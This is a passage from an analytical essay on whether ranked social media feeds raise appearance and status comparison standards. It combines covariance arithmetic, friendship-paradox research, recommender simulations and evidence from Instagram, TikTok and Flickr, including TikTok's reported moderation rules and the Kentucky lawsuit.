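A person without Reels would likely watch some strangers on another app, so the holdout test overstates how many strangers Reels added to her day. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, ran an experiment with 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. The paid participants cut their time on the app by about two-thirds. YouTube gained more of the freed time than any other app, followed by whichever of Meta's two apps they were still free to use, and then TikTok.

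All of these experiments measured time spent, visits and departures, but none measured whom people compared themselves with or how they rated their own looks or success. A user could spend 50% more time on Instagram because of Reels and still compare herself with her classmates.

### Did strangers drive friends away?

Ranking may have caused some of the fall in friends' posts, so the two explanations are compatible. Boasberg wrote that the norm against public posting resulted partly from the other five changes, including better recommendations. This could happen if a classmate posts a birthday clip and it ranks below a dozen professional videos. Few of her friends see it, so it gets four likes instead of forty, and she sends the next one to a group chat. The software then has one fewer friend's post to show and one more place for a stranger's.

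The first step is well established. Only a fraction of an account's followers see each new post, and those who rarely interact with the account are the least likely to, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram engagement rates provide insight into reach*. There is much less evidence that this discourages people from posting. *PSA*, a column in Muse by Clios, is only one media buyer's account of hesitating to post among skincare advertisements, influencers and AI-generated travel videos. Altiorem reports that nearly a third of social media users post less than they did a year ago, with the greatest change among the youngest adults, but the figure does not measure their reasons.

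People were already sharing less in their feeds by around 2018, according to Meta documents that Feiner reported on from the trial. Reels launched in 2020, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have sped it up. Altiorem dates the first algorithmic recommendation systems on social media to 2009, so ranked feeds could have helped discourage sharing before Reels. Group chats were also spreading in those years, and they would have drawn personal news out of the feed even without ranking.

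Even in the Reels holdout, comparing how often users with and without Reels posted could not show whether recommending strangers' videos discourages people from posting. A user without Reels still has friends who see them, so her posts compete with Reels for those friends' attention, just as everyone else's do. To measure the effect, Meta would have to withhold strangers' videos from whole circles of friends and see whether those circles posted more.

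The answer matters for comparison because the people who stop posting may not be typical. If the girl's classmates stop because their dinners look dull beside a stranger's, then comparison is removing ordinary people from her feed. Mosseri described the modern friends' feed as one friend in fifty posting "a polished moment". No experiment has tested whether people with the least to show off stop posting first. If they do, the friends she sees in her feed would seem more impressive on average, even though her friends hadn't changed. She may still get the blurry pictures in stories and group chats, which the 5% figure for Instagram's main feed doesn't count.

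## When does popularity bias raise the comparison standard?

When a recommender gives most of a platform's views to a few accounts, the exposure average rises only if those accounts belong to people who are unusually good-looking or rich. Simple algebra gives the size of the increase.

### Views and the trait have to go together

Suppose a platform has $N$ people, and person $i$ has level $x_i$ of some trait and receives $w_i$ views. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar w$ be the plain averages, in which everyone counts once. The covariance of views and the trait is the average of their products minus the product of their averages:

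$$\text{cov}(w,x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i x_i - \bar w\,\bar x$$

All the views together come to $N\bar w$. Adding $\bar w\,\bar x$ to both sides and dividing by $\bar w$ therefore gives the exposure average:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \bar x + \frac{\text{cov}(w,x)}{\bar w}$$

The last term, which we call the tilt, is positive if people with more of the trait tend to get more views, negative if they tend to get fewer, and zero if views and the trait are unrelated.

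For example, suppose 990 people score 50 for looks and get 10 views each, while ten stars score 80 and get 10,000 views each. The average score is 50.3. The stars receive 100,000 of the 109,900 views, so the average weighted by views is about 77.3. If the stars also scored 50, the weighted average would be 50, however many views they got. If the stars were comedians who scored 20, the weighted average would be about 22.7, and popularity bias would make the people in feeds less good-looking, on average, than the population.

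Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, the tilt can also be written as

$$E - \bar x = \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma_w}{\bar w} \cdot \sigma_x$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between views and the trait, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_x$ are their standard deviations. Popularity bias makes views more unequal, which raises the middle factor and so magnifies any correlation that already exists. In the example, the standard deviation of views is nine times their average. With views that unequal, a correlation of only 0.05 would raise the exposure average by 0.45 standard deviations of the trait.

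Concentration also makes luck matter more. Suppose the platform picked its ten stars by lottery from a population whose looks had a standard deviation of 10 points. Because the stars supply 91% of the views, the exposure average in any one lottery would typically differ from the plain average by about 3 points, in either direction. Over many lotteries, these differences would average out to zero.

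The comparison standard moves by only a fraction $\lambda$ of the tilt, where $\lambda$ is the weight the viewer gives the feed. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the 27-point tilt in the example raises the standard by 5.4 points.

### Friends are not a fair sample either

A feed of friends is itself biased toward popular people. In 1991 the sociologist Scott Feld pointed out, using a survey of friendships among high-school girls, that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Researchers now call this the friendship paradox. *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) reports Feld's finding that, of 146 girls with at least one mutual friend, 80 had fewer friends than their friends had on average, 41 had more and 25 had the same number.

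The explanation is that a girl with ten friends appears on ten girls' lists of friends, and a girl with one friend appears on one. The number of friends therefore plays the part of exposure. If it is also the trait in question, the covariance becomes a variance, and with $k$ for the number of friends,

$$E = \bar k + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\bar k}$$

This tilt exists in any network where some people have more friends than others, because the variance in friend counts is then positive. Lee and Jo (2026) review three decades of research on it in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*. They report that in May 2011, Facebook's 721 million active users had 190 friends on average, while the average friend, counting each person once per friendship, had about 635.

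In 2014 Eom and Jo extended the idea to traits other than popularity and called the result the generalized friendship paradox. If people with many friends also tend to have more of some trait, then people's friends will on average have more of it than they do. When Eom and Jo tested this on scientists, treating co-authors as friends, between 72% and 93% fell below their co-authors' average on measures such as citations and publications. Their companion paper, *Generalized friendship paradox in networks with tunable degree-attribute correlation* (Jo and Eom, 2014), traced the effect across a whole network to a positive correlation between number of connections and the trait. This is the covariance formula with friends in place of views.

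The effect can be large for traits that people either have or lack. Lerman and colleagues, whose work Lee and Jo describe, simulated networks in which 5% of people had a trait and the best-connected people were the most likely to have it. In some of these networks, 60% to 80% of people saw the trait in most of the people they were connected to. If the trait were owning a large kitchen, most people in those networks would think that most people had one, when only 5% did.

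Counting each friendship once gives extra weight to users with many friends, both as viewers and as people viewed. We can count each user equally by giving everyone a feed of the same length, divided evenly among their friends. The sixteen-year-old fills a tenth of the feed of a friend who has ten friends, but a five-hundredth of the feed of a friend who has 500. Her exposure is the sum of her shares of all her friends' feeds. *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (2020) shows that the average user's friends have more of a trait than the average user if and only if the trait is positively correlated with exposure.

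A trait can correlate with having many friends without meeting that condition. Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2021), in *Node-based Generalized Friendship Paradox fails*, proved that the paradox can fail for the average user even when the correlation between the trait and the number of friends is close to 1. It rarely fails in practice. They studied Facebook networks from 100 American institutions, using the share of a user's friends who had the same gender as the user as the trait, and the two ways of averaging disagreed in nine. When Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2024), in *A comprehensive generalization of the Friendship Paradox to weights and attributes*, assigned traits at random, the paradox failed about half the time, as expected when views and the trait are unrelated.

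### Following makes the tilt steeper

On Twitter a user can follow a film star who doesn't follow back, so the popularity gap between users and the accounts they follow can be larger than in a network of mutual friends. Hodas, Kooti and Lerman (2013), in *Friendship Paradox Redux*, studied 5.8 million Twitter users and the 194 million links between them. The data came from 2009, when Twitter still showed posts newest first. About 99% of users had fewer followers than the average for the accounts they followed. The gap was about tenfold for many users but about ten-thousandfold for a second large group, which Hodas and colleagues attributed to people following celebrities. Another study in Lee and Jo's review found that a randomly chosen Twitter user had 42 followers on average, while an account that such a user followed had about 1,600.

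Accounts with many followers also posted more often, and 88% of users posted less than the average account they followed. Popular accounts therefore get extra exposure even in a chronological feed, which doesn't rank posts by engagement, because they appear in more people's feeds and take up more space in each.

Similar but less extreme patterns appear on Instagram. Lee and Jo report that Serafimov and colleagues studied a network of about 45,000 users and found that 59% to 86% fell below the average of the accounts they were linked to on measures such as likes and comments received.

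Such percentages can mislead because most people fall below the average of almost any group in which a few members score very high. In the earlier example, 990 of the 1,000 people would score below the average of 50.3 even if everyone got the same number of views. Kooti, Hodas and Lerman avoided this problem in *Network Weirdness* (2014) by also comparing users with the median of the accounts they were linked to. On both Twitter and Digg, a site for sharing news links, most users had fewer followers than most of the accounts they followed. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) reports the same pattern for 70% to 90% of people in several networks.

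Kooti and colleagues then shuffled the traits at random among the users. The comparisons with the median mostly disappeared, but those with the average mostly remained, so the latter had depended on a few extreme values. Anyone who reports that most users are poorer than the average person in their feed should therefore run the same test before attributing this to the feed.

### How much happier are friends?

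People can see and compare popularity, but the worry about feeds is mostly about other traits. In *The happiness paradox*, Bollen, Gonçalves and colleagues (2016) studied mood among 39,110 Twitter users. They counted users who followed each other as friends and scored the emotional tone of up to 3,200 of each user's tweets. While 94.3% of users were less popular than their friends on average, only 58.5% were less happy. The happiness figure fell to 50.1% when they shuffled the happiness scores, so the excess over chance was real but modest.

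This is what we would expect, since happiness and popularity were only weakly correlated (about 0.1). But the pattern did not hold within every group. Among the unhappier users, more popular users were slightly less happy, yet 66.6% of the group were less happy than their friends. Bollen and colleagues suggest that moods may spread between friends. Their score measures what people write in public, which may be more cheerful than they feel. This is less of a drawback for studying feeds than for studying happiness, because users see only each other's tweets.

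Bollen and colleagues cautioned against widespread use of social media because they expected users to compare themselves unfavourably with their friends, but they did not measure whether users did. Two other studies in Lee and Jo's review point in different directions on this question. In one, Charness and colleagues placed people in laboratory networks of 20, in a game where each player gained more from acting when others acted more. Players who learned only their neighbours' average action chose higher levels of action than players who learned the average for everyone. They kept doing so after moving to other positions in the network, which gave them a chance to notice that their neighbours were not typical. So people may treat an unrepresentative sample as typical.

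Yan and colleagues asked 85,500 Facebook users whether they were satisfied with their number of friends, and 47% wanted more. The more friends users had, the more likely they were to want more. If a sample biased toward popular people had caused this wish, it should instead have faded among users who already had more friends than their friends did.

The friendship paradox also depends on how close people are. Bagrow and colleagues ranked the contacts of about 90,000 mobile phone users by how much each user communicated with them. Users had more contacts than their closest contacts did, the reverse of the paradox. The paradox came from more distant acquaintances. A ranking system that favours close friends, as Facebook's did after 2018, could therefore show users a fairer sample than an unranked list of everyone they know.

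### Does recommendation add to the tilt?

Recommendations raise the comparison standard only if the people they show are more popular or better looking than the people the user would otherwise have seen. A comparison with the average person is not enough, because feeds of friends and followed accounts already skew toward popular and good-looking people.

The covariance formula can make this comparison too. Suppose a recommender multiplies person $i$'s existing views by $m_i$. The exposure average then changes from $E$ to

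$$E' = E + \frac{\text{cov}_w(m,x)}{\bar m_w}$$

where the subscript $w$ means that each person counts in proportion to their existing views. The average rises only if the recommender gives the largest boosts to people who stand higher on the trait than those already in the feed.

When stars already dominate a feed, the comparison standard has little room to rise. In the first example, doubling the ten stars' views would raise the exposure average only from 77.3 to 78.6. If the recommender instead moved half of the stars' views to the other 990 people, the average would fall to 63.6. Switching to recommended videos could therefore lower the standard for somebody whose feed was mainly film stars and raise it for somebody who followed only classmates.

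The Facebook figures allow a rough estimate for a feed of friends. Users had an average of 190 friends, while their friends had an average of 635, which implies that the standard deviation of friend counts was about 1.5 times the mean. If looks had a correlation of 0.2 with the number of friends, friends would be about 0.3 standard deviations better looking than the average user. Recommended strangers would raise the exposure average only if they were better looking than that. The 0.2 correlation is only an illustration, and separate evidence is needed on whether views correlate with looks or wealth.

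### A bigger pool has better extremes

Recommendation can also raise the average of what users see without any popularity bias, because it searches many more posts. The best of 100 posts typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, while the best of a million scores about 4.9 above it.

Some of that advantage carries over to any trait that is correlated with the score. Measure the score $s$ and the trait $x$ in standard deviations from their averages. If their correlation is $r$, then

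$$x = r s + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is unrelated to the score and averages out to zero. Picking a post for its high score therefore raises the expected trait by $r$ times as much. With a correlation of 0.2, the person in the best of 100 posts would stand about 0.5 standard deviations above average on the trait, and the person in the best of a million about 1.0.

The difference is larger for someone who keeps scrolling, because a small pool has few high-scoring posts. The top 40 of 100 posts average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean score, while the top 40 of a million average about 4.2. With the same correlation of 0.2, the people in the girl's forty posts would be 0.2 standard deviations above average in the first case and more than 0.8 in the second. Pool size matters less beyond a million posts. With a billion, the person in the top post would be only about a quarter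 of a standard deviation higher.

These figures assume that strangers and friends have the same average on both the score and the trait, that the software finds the best posts, and that the correlation holds among extreme scores. The last assumption is the weakest. A post might reach the top because it suits one viewer's interest in sourdough, so the correlation with looks could vanish among the top posts. If strangers also score lower on average, as in the ranking example above, part of the advantage disappears.

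The covariance formula still holds here. If every account received the same total number of views, the exposure average across all views would equal the plain average, however the software matched posts to viewers. A larger pool raises the exposure average because the software can select more strictly, giving more views to people whose traits help their scores. This effect has a different cause from popularity bias, so it needs a different remedy. Limiting how much the software favours already popular accounts would not change a feed of forty unknown people who each reached the top because of their looks.

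### How far ranking rules concentrate attention

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated a small platform to see how different ranking rules distribute views. A thousand software agents posted, commented and reacted for 60 simulated days. Each saw feeds of ten posts, all less than 72 hours old, and chose at random which to respond to. The table shows the results for a network in which a few accounts have very many connections. The Gini index measures how unequally exposure is distributed, from 0 if every account or post gets the same amount to nearly 1 if one gets it all.

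| Ranking rule | Current posts that reached anyone | Gini, posts | Gini, creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from everyone | 38% | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Most reactions first, from everyone | 2% | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Collaborative filtering | nearly 100% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Newest first, mostly from followed accounts | 93% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Most reactions first, mostly from followed accounts | 74% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
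| Score mixing several signals | 98% | 0.46 | 0.42 |

When posts with the most reactions were shown first, about half of the creators were never shown to anyone. A few lucky early reactions moved a post up, which brought it more views and more reactions. At ten hours old, a post's reaction count had a correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure.

Because the agents reacted at random, the winners were no better than the losers at anything. Views in the simulation were almost as concentrated as they could be, but there was no reason to expect this to raise the comparison standard. As in the example of the ten stars chosen by lottery, a high Gini index, which critics of platforms often cite, is not evidence of a higher standard.

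The result changed when feeds showed the posts with the most reactions first but drew 60% of their posts from followed accounts. Exposure was about as unequal among creators as before, but the best-connected creators got most of it. Compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first, creators with fewer than about 30 connections gained almost nothing, while those with the most connections gained around 10,000 appearances over the 60 days. If people with many connections are also better looking, this ranking would raise the average looks of the people users see above the level the network already produces. In a network where everyone had a similar number of connections, the Gini index for creators' exposure under the same rule was only 0.43.

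Collaborative filtering spread views very evenly, but Morini and colleagues acknowledge that this finding may not carry over to real platforms. Real users don't react at random, and earlier studies found that collaborative filtering favours popular items when its data come from people who already favour them. Their mixed score is closer to what X does, since it combines how recent a post is, whether the user follows its author, past interactions and shared topics. It increased inequality among creators somewhat, from 0.33 to 0.42.

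### Suggestions of whom to follow

Platforms also influence exposure by suggesting accounts to follow, and the effect lasts as long as the user follows those accounts. Morini and colleagues summarize simulations by Fabbri and colleagues and by Ferrara and colleagues in which such suggestions could make exposure more unequal over time, as accounts with many followers gained still more.

The friendship paradox is one reason recommendations can favor popular accounts. A simple way to suggest accounts is to search among the friends of a user's friends, and this search reaches well-connected people more often than others. *Network Weirdness* recommends a version of it for finding more interesting content, which is to pick a person to follow and then follow a random account they follow instead. The bias toward well-connected people can also grow with each further step. Lee and Jo report that in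 176 villages in Honduras, Ghasemian and Christakis found that friends of friends had more friends than friends did, and that the gap kept widening up to six steps away.

### What real platforms show

Attention on real platforms is very unequal too. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found that interactions were highly concentrated and that this barely changed over time, most noticeably on X and Gab, a smaller network. But the data cover interactions rather than views, so a post that millions of people watched without interacting would count for little.

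Play counts are public on TikTok, which makes exposure easier to measure there. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded them every hour for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. The accounts were all chosen for their politics, so they can't show how unequal views are on TikTok as a whole. According to the audit, plays also reflect both what the algorithm distributes and what the audience does with it, and only TikTok's own records could separate the two. This matters less for estimating the exposure average than for blaming the algorithm. Somebody who rated the people in a random sample of TikTok videos, and weighted the ratings by plays, could estimate how much unequal exposure shifts the average without knowing what caused it.

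YouTube's recommendations may have spread views more widely in at least one period. Morini and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Zhou and colleagues as evidence that recommendation can increase the overall diversity of what people watch. YouTube has changed its ranking several times since then, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that recommendation always concentrates views.

### Beautiful photographs on Flickr

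The photo-sharing site Flickr is a rare case where researchers measured both popularity and a visible quality for millions of people. In *Beautiful and damned*, Aiello, Svetlichnaya and colleagues (2017) analysed about 15 billion photographs from nearly 40 million public profiles. They defined "beauty" as the quality of the photograph, and told the people who checked their ratings to ignore the appeal of the subject, so a fine picture of a spider should count as beautiful. The study is therefore about skill with a camera and doesn't show whether feeds favour good-looking people.

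A neural network scored each photograph, and a user's quality was the average score of their public photographs. The scores correlated moderately (0.48) with human ratings of 3,000 images.

Attention was far more unequal than quality. The Gini index was 0.98 for the average number of favourites (Flickr's version of likes) that a user's photographs received, but only 0.29 for quality. Nearly 80% of users received no favourites. Many skilled photographers were neglected, and those who got little response tended not to stay active for long.

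Better photographers had somewhat more followers, with a correlation of 0.22. Across all users, 43% produced work of above-average quality. For 65% of users, the share was higher among the accounts they followed, and for nearly a fifth it was at least twice as high. So a weak correlation can noticeably change what most people see when some accounts have far more followers than others.

The true correlation may be weaker still. Aiello and colleagues trained their neural network on a measure of quality that Flickr had derived from users' interactions. If popular photographers attract more interactions regardless of skill, the network may have learned to give high quality scores to photos in a popular style.

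Aiello and colleagues also matched users who began following better photographers with similar users who had followed someone no better than themselves. The quality of the first group's own photographs rose by 2% the following week, while the second group showed no significant change. This resembles assimilation, although the users chose whom to follow, so those who picked better photographers may already have been trying to improve. But users became less active when the people they followed were much better or much worse than they were. If beginners leave because everyone around them is so good, the average quality on the site rises even though nobody has improved.

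### When a platform pays in attention

A platform can also deliberately make more skilled creators more popular. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) models a platform that earns money from advertisements. Creators differ in ability and topic, and each viewer cares about one topic. The quality of a post is the creator's ability multiplied by their effort. Creators want attention, which the platform controls and can use to reward them. Better posts keep viewers on the platform, where it can show them more advertisements.

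The most profitable policy divides creators into four groups by ability. The least able get no audience and stop posting. The next group reaches only viewers who like their topic. Above them, "fledgling influencers" also reach some viewers who don't care about the topic, and "global influencers" reach everyone. Showing a football video to someone who dislikes football wastes their time, but the larger audience motivates a gifted creator to work harder. Football fans then put up with more advertisements.

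Suppose there are four equally popular topics, effort costs creators the square of effort, each unit of attention is worth 1 to them, and the cost to viewers is 0.1. Creators with ability below 0.2 post nothing, and those between 0.2 and 0.4 reach a quarter of viewers. Above 0.4, the audience grows with the square of ability until creators at 0.8 reach everyone. If ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 among all creators and 0.6 among those who still post. Weighted by exposure, the average is 0.71. About half of the rise occurs because the least able creators stop posting, and the other half because the most able get a larger audience.

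Able creators also put in more effort, which further raises the quality that viewers see. In the covariance formula, both the trait itself and its correlation with views increase. The girl would be watching more talented people who had also spent more time on details such as lighting.

The model makes strong assumptions: a single platform knows everyone's ability, viewers can't skip what bores them, and users can't choose a feed of only the accounts they follow. The existence of viral stars fits the model's predictions, but it also fits the simulation in which the stars won by luck. "Ability" here means skill at making good posts, so the model predicts higher standards for looks or wealth only if beauty or money helps people make posts that viewers like.

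Chen and colleagues also consider a platform that aims to benefit its users. If it gives most weight to viewers, it treats creators just as the profit-seeking platform does but drops the advertisements. It lets less able people back in only if it gives enough weight to creators. But viewers in the model gain from good posts and never feel worse for having watched them. If comparison hurt them, they would have their own reason to want more ordinary people in the feed.

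If advertising earns enough, the platform does better by paying its best creators money and showing their posts only to people who like the topic. Global influencers then disappear, although the least able creators still have no audience.

### When unknown accounts break through

An interest graph can also weaken popularity bias. In a feed of followed accounts, a post by someone with 90 followers reaches at most 90 people unless others share it. TikTok's For You feed shows most videos to people who don't follow the creator, so reach depends only loosely on follower count, according to the TikTok audit.

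*Shorter Is Different* (2024) found signs of this in China by comparing Kuaishou, a short-video app, with Bilibili, where videos are typically longer. Creators whose videos usually drew few views were more likely to have a hit (a video among the 5% most viewed on its platform) on Kuaishou than on Bilibili. The same creator's videos also varied more in rank on Kuaishou, while popular creators on Bilibili tended to stay popular. The two platforms differ in their audiences and in much else besides their algorithms, so the comparison can't show that recommendation caused the difference. It does show that a short-video platform doesn't have to give the same people all the attention.

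Whether this lowers the exposure average depends on who the newcomers are. If the platform in the first example replaced its ten stars every morning with ten new people who also scored 80, thousands of people would be stars for a day over the course of a year. The Gini index for creators would fall, but the exposure average on any given day would still be 77.3. That average would fall only if some of the newcomers looked like the other 990. An ordinary-looking plumber whose clip spreads because he is funny would lower it. An unknown nineteen-year-old whose clip spreads because of her looks would leave it unchanged, or raise it if she displaced a less attractive celebrity.

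## Do feeds favour attractive people?

Popularity bias raises the average attractiveness of the people users see only if good-looking people tend to get more views. This could happen in three ways. Viewers may watch attractive people for longer, so a system built to predict viewing time learns to show them. A company may tell its moderators or engineers to limit the reach of people it considers ugly. Or creators may notice what gets views and post more of it, so that many videos feature good-looking people before the system ranks them.

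How a company can change the result depends on why its feed favours attractive people. If the cause is a rule, the company can drop it overnight. If the cause is viewers' habits, the company can give them less weight in the score but can't remove them. Once creators have adapted to the ranking, even a chronological feed will show the faces and bodies that the ranking used to promote.

### Muscles on TikTok

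A system that predicts engagement can learn to favour good-looking people without any label for beauty, but only if viewers engage more with videos of them. The most recent evidence on whether they do concerns muscle. In *The Body as Status*, Curry, Chu and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,210 videos from #GymTok, TikTok's muscle-building community. The sample came from a larger collection of videos posted between January 2019 and January 2025, which Chu had helped to compile using search terms such as "swole". An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the people on screen with reference pictures and sorted them into four body types: underfat, average, athletic and bodybuilder.

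Videos of athletic people and bodybuilders got more views, likes, comments and shares than videos of underfat or average people. Videos of underfat and average people did about equally well, and the only detectable difference between videos of athletic people and bodybuilders was in shares. So looking muscular seems to help a video, but looking extremely muscular seems to add little.

Curry and colleagues suggest that TikTok's algorithm amplifies muscular bodies, but their counts can't separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's. Suppose 20,000 people see a bodybuilder's video and 5% like it, while 10,000 see a video by a man of average build and 8% like it. The bodybuilder gets 1,000 likes and the other man 800, even though a larger share of viewers liked the other man's video. The bodybuilder's extra reach might come from the ranking or from a larger following. Comparing likes per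 view would better show what viewers prefer once they have seen a video.

Whatever their cause, extra views for muscular people would tend to raise the exposure average. But the average depends on total views, and a few viral videos accounted for much of the engagement in this sample. If two or three of the most popular videos feature thin people, they can cancel out a tendency among typical videos.

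There are other reasons for caution. The human coders marked a visible body in 893 videos, but the AI model assigned a body type in at least 1,409, so it may have based some labels on a forearm or a distant figure. Two members of the team have given expert testimony on related matters. More importantly, people who watch videos about muscle presumably like looking at it, and a muscular body may make no difference in videos on other subjects, such as baking. The study also didn't measure facial attractiveness.

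### Swimwear on Instagram

An audit of Instagram came closer to isolating the effect of the ranking, because it compared what creators posted with what their followers saw. *Undress or fail* (Kayser-Bril) describes the audit, which AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, ran with the European Data Journalism Network between February and May 2020. They asked 26 volunteers to install a browser add-on and follow some of 37 professional creators from 12 countries, most of whom worked in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. The add-on opened Instagram's home page at regular intervals and recorded the posts at the top.

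The team analysed 1,737 posts published by the creators. Image-recognition software found women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 21% of them. But these posts made up 30% of what the volunteers saw from the same accounts. Posts with women in bikinis or underwear were 54% more likely to appear than their share of the creators' output would predict, and posts with bare-chested men were 28% more likely. Posts of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely.

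In the audit's methods paper, Schacht (2020) reports slightly different excesses, 56% for women and 35% for men, and describes several weaknesses. A few volunteers supplied a large share of the data, so the overall figures would exaggerate the effect if those volunteers happened to follow the creators who posted the most swimwear. Schacht therefore compared each volunteer's feed with the posts from the accounts that volunteer followed. Most feeds showed the same pattern, but around a third did not.

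Another problem is that the statistical test treated every sighting of a post as a separate piece of evidence, although the add-on recorded 3,177 sightings of only 549 posts, nearly six per post. A few bikini photos that stayed near the top of feeds for days could make the result look more certain than it is. The audit is decent evidence that these volunteers saw a higher share of photos showing bare skin than the creators posted, but much weaker evidence about Instagram's users in general.

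Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed. It told AlgorithmWatch that it ranked posts by the content and accounts a user had shown interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". That is a good reply to the suspicion of a rule favouring swimwear. But a system that predicts engagement could still learn to favour swimwear from users' behaviour, without treating it as a factor.

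Kayser-Bril also cites a patent, published in 2015, in which Facebook engineers listed the "state of undress" of people in a picture among the things that could help predict engagement. They described basing the prediction on the behaviour of all users as well as that of the person looking at the feed. The patent shows that engineers considered these methods, but companies patent many things they never use. AlgorithmWatch had hoped to recruit more volunteers, but later closed the project after what it described as threats from Facebook.

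Showing skin is also different from being attractive. If a woman posts five photos of her lunch and one of herself in a bikini, and her followers see the bikini photo and two of the lunches, they are still comparing themselves with the same woman, but her body makes up a larger share of what they see from her than it would in a chronological feed. The volunteers followed all of these accounts, so the feed changed what they saw without recommending any strangers. A later Dutch experiment by AlgorithmWatch and three news organisations found that Instagram probably favoured pictures of faces over pictures containing text. That would increase the number of people in a feed, but it isn't evidence that the faces were attractive.

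### Posts that prompt comparison

In internal studies from 2020 and 2021, Meta's staff estimated how much of what people saw on Instagram tended to prompt negative comparisons of appearance, and how much rarely did. They made separate estimates for Explore, which recommends posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, the main feed, and Stories, where posts vanish after a day. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

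| Share of what people saw | Explore | Feed | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that prompts negative appearance comparison | 18% | 14% | 9% |
| Content that seldom prompts it | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| First row as a share of both | 62% | 58% | 60% |

The figures don't show that recommendations strongly favour content that prompts comparison. Explore had twice as much of the troubling content as Stories (first row), but it also had nearly twice as much of the harmless content. Among posts that fell into either category, about three-fifths were troubling everywhere. The figures may show only that a larger part of Explore fell into one category or the other.

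They don't rule out a tilt either. The last row doesn't settle the matter, because harmless posts don't necessarily offset troubling ones the way a plain face offsets a pretty one in the exposure average. A picture of a dog, for example, contains no people, so it doesn't lower the average attractiveness of the people in a feed. If comparison depends on how many troubling posts somebody sees, the relevant figures are eighteen per hundred posts on Explore and nine per hundred on Stories, whatever the other posts show.

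A post can also prompt comparison when the person who posted it isn't beautiful. An ordinary classmate who has just lost weight might bother the girl more than a film star does. And people post different things in the three parts of the app and open them for different reasons, so even a large gap between Explore and Stories would not show that ranking had caused it.

### TikTok's instructions to moderators

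TikTok appears to have had a deliberate rule favouring attractive people. In March 2020, The Intercept, in *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor*, published an internal document listing reasons to keep a video out of the For You feed. The reasons included "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks", too many wrinkles, an obvious beer belly and dwarfism. Slums and dilapidated housing also counted against a video, and moderators were to check ordinary houses for a crack in the wall or shabby decorations. Beautiful rural scenery could be exempt.

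The stated reason was that videos like these could make new users less likely to stay, particularly if they showed little besides one person. Josh Gartner, a TikTok spokesman, instead called the rules "an early blunt attempt at preventing bullying" and said that TikTok had stopped using them before The Intercept obtained them. The document doesn't mention bullying, and Gartner didn't explain why. Sources told The Intercept that the rules had been in use until at least late 2019.

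The document's existence is not in dispute, and TikTok effectively admitted in its reply that such rules were once in force. It is unclear how widely moderators applied them. The rules were aimed mainly at what new users saw, which makes commercial sense because a ranking system has the least information about new users' tastes. TikTok seems to have assumed that everyone would prefer to see attractive people in nice rooms, and to have had moderators apply that assumption until the system had more data on each user.

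Crude as the rule was, it may have done less to the exposure average than its wording suggests. Suppose that looks follow a bell curve and that views are otherwise unrelated to them. Removing the least attractive 10% of people then raises the average by

$$\frac{\varphi(1.28)}{0.9} \approx 0.2$$

standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and 1.28 is the distance of the cut-off below the mean. The earlier example of a ranker that searched a million posts, with a correlation of only 0.2 between score and looks, gave a rise of more than 0.8. Both figures are illustrations. But they do suggest that a mild preference among viewers, applied to a very large pool, could matter more than a ban on "ugly" people. For the people it excluded, of course, the rule mattered a great deal.

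Other guidelines that The Intercept reviewed suggest that TikTok also added videos of attractive people to the app. Staff posing as ordinary users were to copy popular videos from Instagram, and those looking for "Nice Looking" material could try the hashtag #BeachGirl. TikTok replied that it had searched its moderation guidelines and found no such language.

### The Kentucky complaint

A more recent allegation concerns the algorithm itself. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued TikTok, accusing it of harming young users and misleading the public about their safety. His office redacted the complaint so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio reporters could read about 30 pages of confidential material by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint.

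According to the Associated Press article *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky alleges that TikTok changed its algorithm to show fewer "not attractive subjects" after noting in an internal report that the For You feed contained a high volume of them. Kentucky argues that with this change the company promoted "a narrow beauty norm" despite knowing that doing so could harm young users.

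News coverage has sometimes claimed more than the wording it quotes. In *States probed TikTok for years*, Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) write that TikTok retooled its algorithm to amplify people it viewed as beautiful, but the passage they quote from the complaint is about showing fewer unattractive people. Those two changes can have very different effects on the average, as the calculation for the bottom 10% shows. The quoted passages also leave out when TikTok made the change, how it decided who was unattractive and how much the feed changed afterwards.

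TikTok's spokesman Alex Haurek said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and he defended the app's safety features for minors. In his published statement, he neither confirmed nor denied the alleged change to the algorithm. The earlier moderation document makes the allegation more believable because it shows that people at TikTok had once thought in these terms. But instructing human moderators is different from changing ranking software, and the public record doesn't show whether the internal report came before or after those instructions.

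No court has decided whether the allegation is true. On 20 February 2026, Kentucky judge Kathryn Gabhart refused TikTok's request to dismiss the case but did not rule on its merits (WKYU, *Kentucky TikTok lawsuit calling app harmful to teens can move forward*, 2026). By October 2026, no jury had heard any of the cases against TikTok over harm to young users (NPR, *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms*, 2026).

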